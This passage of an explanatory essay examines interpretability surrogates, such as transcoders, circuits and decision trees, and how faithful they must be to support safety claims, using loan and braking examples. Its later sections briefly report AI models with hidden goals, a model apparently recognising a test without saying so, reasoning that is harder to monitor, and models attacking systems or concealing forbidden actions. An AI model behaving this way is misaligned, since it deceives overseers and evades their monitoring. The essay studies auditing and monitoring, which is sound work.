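Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The simplest possible surrogate uses only one input. The best such surrogate is 1.9*x*₁ if it uses income and 1.9*x*₂ if it uses postcode. The weight is 1.9 rather than 1 because each input also stands in for the other, which usually moves with it. Both surrogates have an *R*² of (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95.

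The two surrogates would lead to conflicting advice for a refused applicant. Earning one standard deviation more would actually raise the score by 1, but the income surrogate predicts an increase of 1.9 and the postcode surrogate predicts no change.

The two surrogates' outputs differ by 1.9(*x*₁ − *x*₂), so they disagree most on applicants whose income doesn't match their postcode. For someone with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, the income surrogate returns 1.9, the postcode surrogate returns −1.9 and the network returns 0. If the inputs are normally distributed, only about one applicant in 130,000 has a mismatch this large, so a random test would probably include none of them. The bank can instead invent such an applicant and run the network on those inputs. With a real network, the bank would need to treat the result with some caution, because the network may behave oddly on inputs unlike its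 training data.

### Transcoders with different random seeds

A transcoder has thousands of features and starts training from random values, so two equally good surrogates have much more room to differ. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed within each pair. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose read and write directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

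| Features in each transcoder | Recurring features | Their share of activations | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% | 48% |

In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 70% of the activations a reader would see came from features with no counterpart in the other run. Making the transcoders about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of recurring features. The two runs may agree somewhat more than these figures indicate, because if one transcoder represents a concept with one feature and the other uses two, the concept might not count as a match.

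Many of the recurring features are near-copies of single neurons in the original MLP. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and a strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output. A transcoder feature has the same form, so one feature can reproduce nearly all of such a neuron's contribution, which keeps the number of active features low. The neuron is the same whatever the seed, so separate runs learn the same feature.

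The other features seem to have no such fixed target. After training, the typical one still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its random starting direction, compared with close to zero for features that matched a neuron. Two runs with different starting directions therefore end up with different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in a pair of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, where 83% of the features that matched a neuron recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

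In another experiment, on transcoders with about 260,000 features, starting every feature near a neuron's direction raised the share whose input direction resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, only faster. Two transcoders can therefore reconstruct about equally well but have largely different features, depending on where training began. Finding the same features across runs is also weak evidence if the runs share a starting point, since that alone may explain the agreement.

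Another training method gave a different result. With JumpReLU transcoders of the same size, about 67,000 features recurred, but only about 13,000 matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the other recurring features. These may be real structure in the layer that the first method misses, or a product of how JumpReLU transcoders are trained.

### Several circuits for one function

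A circuit consists of the original network's own parts, so one might expect less freedom here. Hadad and colleagues give a small counterexample. Their network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components, *v*₁ to *v*₆. It combines the components by XOR (written ⊕), which for more than two values returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$\underbrace{x_2}_{v_1} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_2} \oplus \underbrace{x_1}_{v_3} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_4} \oplus \underbrace{(x_1 \oplus x_2)}_{v_5} \oplus \underbrace{0}_{v_6} = x_2.$$

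Anything combined with itself by XOR gives 0, so *v*₂ cancels *v*₃, *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, and the output is *x*₂.

The component *v*₁ is a faithful circuit on its own, because it copies *x*₂. The pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ is another, since *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂. These circuits share no components, and neither stays faithful if a component is removed. Three more pairs work equally well, and altogether 16 of the 64 possible subsets give the right answer on every input.

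Ablating single components of the full network doesn't help to choose between these circuits, because removing any one of *v*₁ to *v*₅ changes the output. One could prefer *v*₁ because it is the smallest circuit, but that is a preference for simple explanations and not evidence about the network. A search that deletes one component at a time may also miss *v*₁. It can stop at the circuit *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, which fails if any single component is removed but still works if *v*₂ and *v*₃ are removed together.

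This network was designed to illustrate the problem, but trained networks have it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, checked every possible circuit, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, or over 45,000 across all 85 circuits.

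One neuron can have several interpretations. If its activation is *x*₁ + *x*₂, the four possible inputs give 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. Some of the 45,000 interpretations may therefore be rough descriptions of the same arithmetic rather than rival mechanisms.

Interchange interventions did not identify a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues wrote two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effect each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

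The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was left over for each task. But none of the trained networks had only one circuit interpretation.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers compare the results of repeated searches. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for a copying task of the kind induction circuits handle. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

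In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39, and two from different bands had 0.37. Such different circuit diagrams could suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to those found in every band. Specialised connections should mainly improve accuracy on their own band, but the average improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% of the improvement on their own, depending on the model.

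Swapping internal states between bands also supported a shared mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search draws from a class of interchangeable circuits that all express one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference. However, they treated each attention head and MLP as a unit, so they could have missed differences inside one.

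Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are more pessimistic about changes in wording. Their scoring method makes circuits more stable across new samples of similar prompts, but it didn't remove the differences between sentence templates. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

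They also tested the weight-sparse transformers built by Gao and colleagues, which might be expected to reuse one compact circuit across all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may therefore just have been using the same neurons for more purposes.

Low overlap does not by itself show that the mechanisms differ, as the copying circuits demonstrate. Wu and colleagues describe one case with stronger evidence, in which a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when applied to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits more systematically, applying those from one variant of a task to other variants, and found that they could be much less faithful there. The paper therefore groups examples that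 the model seems to process in similar ways and looks for a separate circuit for each group.

These findings are compatible because replacing common words with rare ones may leave the mechanism unchanged, while rewriting the sentence may change it. Finding out whether the mechanism has changed requires testing each circuit on the other's inputs rather than just comparing their diagrams.

### What to do with the whole set

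Someone choosing among equally faithful surrogates can pick the most flattering one. Reporting all of them, known as the Rashomon set, removes that choice. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the whole set for decision trees and for generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input, but can only sample it for neural networks.

A complete list may be far too long to read, so it needs a summary. *Position* (2024) describes one called model class reliance, which gives the range of a variable's importance across the set. A similar range is easy to work out for the bank. Consider all surrogates of the form *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ with an *R*² of at least 0.95. Their weights must satisfy

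$$(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1.8\,(1-a)(1-b) \le 0.19.$$

The weight on income, *a*, can then be anything from 0 to 2. The true value is 1, but the range also includes 0, so a fidelity of 0.95 doesn't even establish that the network uses income.

Another response is to keep only the claims that all the surrogates agree on. The bank's surrogates disagree about each weight, but *a* + *b* is always between 1.55 and 2.45. The bank can therefore say that an applicant who is one standard deviation higher on both inputs will score roughly 2 points more. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the search for circuits and keeping the connections found in most runs. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

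But agreement is informative only if the class of surrogates is broad enough. If the bank considers only surrogates with one input, they all agree that the network uses just one input, which is false. Cross-layer transcoders could also agree that a layer does nothing, if the sparsity penalty pushes them all towards the same shortcut. Averaging the surrogates may not solve the problem either. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that there may be many equally good combinations.

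The third option is to shrink the set with new tests. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* mentions earlier work by Letham and colleagues that searches for two well-fitting models whose predictions differ as much as possible. This is especially useful for surrogates, because you can run the original network on the input where they disagree and discard whichever is wrong. For the applicant with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, the network returns 0 and a surrogate returns *a* − *b*. If the bank keeps only surrogates within 0.1 of the network on this one input, the range for *a* shrinks from 0–2 to 0.73–1.27, which rules out both one-input surrogates.

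Testing on new inputs can't distinguish circuits that agree on every input, like those of Hadad and colleagues. Distinguishing them requires intervening inside the network, and in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, many explanations remained even after such interventions. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. But they question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

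That is reasonable when every explanation in the set gives the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who wants to disable the network of Hadad and colleagues can use either circuit, because removing *v*₁ or the pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ makes the network return 0 for every input. But neither circuit alone is a reliable guide to whether *v*₁ is safe to delete. The circuit *v*₂ and *v*₄ works without *v*₁, which suggests that *v*₁ is dispensable, yet deleting *v*₁ disables the full network.

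## How faithful must a surrogate be to support a safety claim?

How faithful a surrogate must be depends on the safety claim it supports. The claim that income affected the decision to refuse one applicant needs evidence about that case, whereas the claim that a model never deceives its users needs evidence about every input and every part of the model. The table lists four kinds of claim about an original network, starting with the easiest to support.

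| Claim | Where the surrogate must be reliable | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This factor influenced this answer | Nowhere, if someone tests the claim on the original | Changing the factor in the original changes the answer |
| Harm stays below a given rate in deployment | On typical inputs | Random samples that limit how often the original is harmful when the surrogate isn't, with an allowance for distribution shift |
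| No input in a given set produces harm | On every input in the set, in at least one direction | A proof that the surrogate's score for harm stays low enough to cover any underestimate |
| The model has no behaviour of a given kind | On every input and in every part of the model | A precise definition of the behaviour, and evidence about everything the surrogate leaves unexplained |

### Influence on a single answer

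A surrogate can reproduce a model's answer but give the wrong reason for it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so a surrogate could copy the predictions fairly well by using race. It would then say that a prediction was made because the person is black, although the original model never uses race.

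Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook a property of a surrogate for a property of the model it approximated. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

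Testing the original network would settle a dispute over whether a factor influenced its answer, but a more faithful surrogate would not. The test is to change the factor, hold the other inputs fixed and run the network again. If the answer changes, the factor influenced it, even if the surrogate that suggested the test was a poor one. If the factor is inside the network, the test has to intervene on the network's activations.

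A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose a bank's network rejects anyone with a low income or a past default, and an applicant has both. Changing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so each looks irrelevant until someone changes both at once. With 20 factors there are 190 pairs to test, and a surrogate can help choose which to test first.

### A rate of harm

When a safety claim is about a rate, the union bound says that the network's rate of harm is at most the surrogate's rate of harm plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Suppose a bank will tolerate ten harmful approvals per million applications, and its surrogate tree would make four. The models can then disagree on at most six applications per million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 500,000 random applications without a disagreement. If some kinds of applicant could become twice as common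 next year, both rates could double, so the models can disagree on at most one application per million today, and showing this takes about 3 million applications without a disagreement.

The bank can accept much lower fidelity if it examines the disagreements, since most of them are probably harmless. Suppose loan officers have read every path in the tree that ends in approval and are satisfied that none is harmful. The tree and the network disagree on 2% of applications. The officers review 1,500 random disagreements and find no harmful approvals, so they can be 95% confident that at most 0.2% of disagreements are harmful approvals. That is 0.2% of 2%, or at most 40 harmful approvals per million applications.

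Without the tree, the officers would have to review 75,000 random applications to support the same limit. A surrogate with 98% fidelity can therefore help show that the rate of harm is far below 2%. The method depends on the officers recognising harmful approvals and on later applicants resembling those in the sample.

### The margin argument

A claim that no input in a set *S* produces harm allows no exceptions. To support it, one needs a score for harm that both models can produce. Suppose the bank regards any approval of an applicant without income as harmful. The score can then be the network's score for approval, which runs from 0 to 1, and the network approves at a threshold *t* of 0.5. Let *h_f* be the original's score and *h_g* the surrogate's. If the two never differ by more than δ on *S*, and the surrogate's score stays below *t* − δ there, then

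$$h_f(x) \le h_g(x) + \delta < (t - \delta) + \delta = t \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

Suppose the tree's highest score for an applicant without income is 0.30, and the network refuses anyone who scores below 0.5. If the network's score is always within δ = 0.10 of the tree's, it can't exceed 0.40, so the network refuses all such applicants. If δ is 0.25, the limit rises to 0.55. The network may still refuse them all, but we can no longer prove it from the tree. If δ is 0.5 or more, the proof would require a tree score below zero, so no tree could support the claim.

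Some proofs that fail with a single δ can succeed with a separate δ for each leaf. Suppose the tree gives 0.10 in one leaf, where its largest error is 0.35, and 0.30 in another, where its largest error is 0.05. The network's score is then at most 0.45 in the first leaf and 0.35 in the second. With a single δ of 0.35 for both, the limit in the second leaf would be 0.65.

Most of the work goes into proving the error bound δ. If a surrogate always returns zero, its largest error is the network's highest score, so proving that δ is small enough amounts to proving the original claim. A surrogate saves work only if it matches the network closely enough that the difference between them is easier to bound than the network's score.

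Current certificates for language models, such as the δ-equivalence bounds of Ladner and Althoff, are too loose to support a safety claim. Suppose a linear classifier with weights *w* computes a harm score from a layer's coordinates. An error of up to δ in each coordinate can change the score by up to δ‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Even for the retrained autoencoder, the median δ was about 50, while the boxes of activations typically extended only about 0.7 from the centre. The score on the original's activations can therefore differ from its value at the centre by only about 0.7‖*w*‖₁. The allowance for the surrogate's error is roughly 70 times as large as that variation. Anyone who needed a limit on this score would do better to calculate it directly from the box, without the autoencoder.

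### Surrogates that only overestimate harm

The margin argument allows for errors in both directions, but only underestimates of harm are dangerous. If a surrogate *u* never scores below the original on *S*, then wherever *u* is below *t*, the original is too, however large the gap between them.

Verification programs can build such a surrogate by replacing each ReLU unit with a straight line. If the unit's output raises the harm score, the line must lie on or above the ReLU curve. If the output lowers the score, the line must lie on or below it. Suppose a small network scores applicants by

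$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where *x*₁ is the average income in the applicant's postcode and *x*₂ is the applicant's own income, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each unit's input *z* then lies between −2 and 2. On that range, ReLU(*z*) is at most *z*/2 + 1 and at least *z*/2. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

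$$h(x) \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 - \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} = x_2 + 1.$$

If the network approves at scores of 0.5 or more, this proves that it refuses everyone with an income below −0.5, whatever their postcode.

The surrogate *u* = *x*₂ + 1 is a poor copy of the network. For an applicant with *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = 1, the network returns 0 and the surrogate returns 2, a gap of half the network's range. The margin argument would fail with this surrogate, because with δ = 2 the surrogate's score would have to fall below −1.5, and its lowest value is 0. The proof instead relies on knowing the direction of the error.

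The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues are one-sided in the same way, since they can only understate a network's accuracy.

One can also raise an ordinary surrogate's scores until it rarely underestimates the network. For example, the bank could take 1,049 random applicants, subtract the tree's score from the network's for each, and add the sixth-largest difference to all the tree's scores. The percentile method that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used for circuits then gives 95% confidence that the raised tree underestimates the network on at most 1% of applicants. This supports a claim about how often the tree underestimates, but not a claim about every applicant.

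A surrogate that rates every input as harmful never underestimates harm, but it can't show that any input is safe. In large networks, the gaps between the lines and the curves accumulate from layer to layer and may push the bound above *t* for every input. A one-sided surrogate doesn't need to match the original closely in general, but it must be tight enough near the threshold to show that the inputs that matter fall below it.

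### Why absence is hardest to show

Suppose an auditor finds a circuit for deception in a replacement model, and intervening on the original network confirms that the circuit works there too. This establishes the behaviour, no matter how much of the original the surrogate leaves out. If the auditor finds no such circuit, the original may still have one in the part the surrogate leaves out.

Good cross-layer transcoders leave about 20% of a layer's variance unexplained. Suppose a dangerous feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its squared size when active about equals the layer's total variance. It would account for 0.01% of the variance, so the unexplained 20% could contain about 2,000 such features. Halving the unexplained variance would still leave room for about 1,000. Training for reconstruction also tends to miss such rare features.

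Reconstruction error doesn't measure other omissions, such as changes in attention and the nodes that pruning removes from attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful surrogate may have too few features to include one for an unsafe concept. Their certificate wouldn't rule this out, because a concept that changes each coordinate by less than δ can be missing from the surrogate without violating the bound. They are encouraged that an error that stays large despite training suggests the surrogate needs more features. Developers could then add features until the error falls.

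The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to find the behaviour if the model had it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the search would find such a goal 80% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%.

Researchers can estimate this detection rate by training models to misbehave and asking auditors who don't know the details to investigate them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test with AI agents as auditors. Agents that could read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so the detection rate in such tests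 may be higher than in real cases.

The claim also has to define the behaviour it rules out. "The model never deceives anyone" doesn't specify which internal states count as deception, so an auditor doesn't know what to look for and can't rule it out. A narrower claim, such as that a particular classifier's score stays below a threshold on a particular set of inputs, gives less reassurance but lets the auditor use the margin argument again.

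### Deploying the readable model

A more drastic option is to remove the unexplained part by deploying the surrogate in place of the original network. Any claim about the surrogate is then a claim about the system in use, so its fidelity to the original no longer matters for safety.

For example, suppose a network controls a vehicle's brakes, and engineers fit a decision tree to its choices. One leaf keeps the current speed when the vehicle is travelling at no more than 20 metres per second and the obstacle ahead is more than 50 metres away. The tree makes a new choice every second, so the vehicle will still be more than 30 metres from the obstacle at the next one. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs at most 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. This calculation covers every situation in the leaf. If the other leaves pass similar checks, the vehicle can always stop for a stationary obstacle,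 provided the brakes and sensors work as assumed. The proof would hold even if the tree copied the network badly, though the ride might be slow or jerky.

Rudin, who prefers to train a readable model from the start, argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". A completely faithful surrogate would equal the original, so nobody would need the original, and any other surrogate misrepresents the original somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users who can't tell which ones should trust neither the explanations nor the black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Rudin and colleagues, repeats the argument.

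Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data in which each input has a clear meaning. According to her, three short rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Her team could read the models, which helped them correct errors in the data, and their most accurate models were sparse.

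Simple models also leave fewer places for mistakes. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, about 73% of surveys would contain one. A surrogate fitted to the recorded answers wouldn't reveal these errors, and anyone looking for the cause of a bad decision would have two models to check.

She sees the main obstacle as commercial. Companies that charge for each prediction from a proprietary model could lose that income if a few published rules worked as well.

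Two parts of her argument seem too strong. First, the bank doesn't have to accept a 10% chance of a mismatch, because it can run both models on each applicant and check whether they agree. But the models could agree for different reasons, so the example about race is a more serious objection than the 90% figure. Second, her claim that a perfect explanation would make the original redundant assumes that the surrogate has to reproduce everything the original does. The formula *x*₂ + 1 can be used to prove something about the network that decides on loans, even though it couldn't replace that network.

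### Replies from defenders of surrogates

Some replies to Rudin are practical. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) supports readable models for tabular data but doubts that they can match deep networks on images and sound. It adds that people may need explanations of older or inaccessible systems, which can only be produced after those systems are built. Language models present a similar practical problem for now, because the sparse transformers Gao and colleagues built need far more computing power than ordinary ones.

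Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not historically required explanations to be strictly true. Scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions that make a theory or model easier to work with. For example, a physicist may ignore friction when calculating how a block slides down a slope, and still learn something true about the block.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for scientific research. Oh argues that explanations can be approximate if researchers state their limits and test what follows from them. The main example is a study in which researchers trained a network to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue, then used explanation methods to see which parts of the images it relied on. The best model focused on nerve tissue and on two cell types other than the beta cells at the centre of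 most accounts of the disease.

The researchers then measured the tissue directly. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. This finding would hold even if the explanation of the network had been wrong, because it comes from measurements of the tissue.

Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it models and defends surrogates mainly for the second purpose. Safety claims are about the model itself, so a mistake about the model is a mistake about the subject of the claim. Oh's defence applies to safety claims only if people test the surrogate's suggestions on the original network, much as the diabetes researchers tested theirs on tissue.

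The comparison with idealisations also depends on knowing something about the error. Ignoring friction is acceptable partly because physicists know that friction slows a sliding block and can estimate by how much. A surrogate meets the same standard if its δ is known or if it only overestimates harm. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the distortion affects the conclusion. Oh acknowledges not having defined measurable criteria for a bounded approximation.

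Rudin and her critics may disagree less than they seem to. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and a summary can still be a good source of hypotheses.

### Alarms and leads

A surrogate can also run alongside the original network to flag cases for human review. Suppose the bank's tree refuses everyone without income, and the bank sends every case on which the two models disagree to a loan officer. If the network approves someone without income, the officer sees the case, so no harmful approval of this kind can go through automatically, however low the tree's fidelity. Lower fidelity does mean more cases for the officers to review. If the models disagree on 4% of a million applications, the officers have 40,000 cases.

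A perfect copy of the network would also copy its harmful approvals, so the alarm would never sound. The best surrogate for this purpose therefore agrees with the original on ordinary cases and is known to behave well on the dangerous ones.

The method is less practical for text. The transcoder adapters for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a different top token from the original model in 9.2% of cases. If mismatches were independent, only about one in 15,000 100-token answers would have no mismatches, so comparing tokens would raise an alarm for almost every answer. Comparing only whether each answer is harmful would raise fewer alarms, but a person or an automated judge would have to assess the answers.

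A surrogate needs the least faithfulness when researchers use it only to choose tests for the original network. Suppose they use a circuit to find 200 prompts that might make a model misbehave, and ten of them do. Those ten failures are real regardless of how the researchers found them, and the other 190 prompts wasted only some computing time. But if none of the 200 prompts works, that is little evidence about how the model would respond to other prompts.

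### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted over the past year towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

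One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions.

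In an investigation of this kind, researchers look for what influenced one action, and they can check their answer on the original network. A monitor can support a claim about a rate, such as how often misbehaviour goes undetected. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains misbehaviour and a monitor catches 90% of these cases, so it misses misbehaviour in one conversation in a million. If the monitor also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, only about one alarm in 112 is real. The 90% would have to be measured on known cases, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. Neither the investigation nor the monitor shows that a model lacks a behaviour.

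Anthropic used surrogates mainly to find leads when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of the model's activations suggesting that it represented its situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. They checked such findings by changing the prompts and using other interpretability techniques.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year before Lindsey's update, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Neither team presents a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that depends on a surrogate's fidelity.

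Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, wants researchers to judge methods by how well they do on measurable tasks connected to safety goals. His example is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. In that work, simple steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, was more effective than complex methods. Steering acts directly on the original network, so researchers can measure its effect on the model's behaviour without first establishing that a surrogate is faithful.
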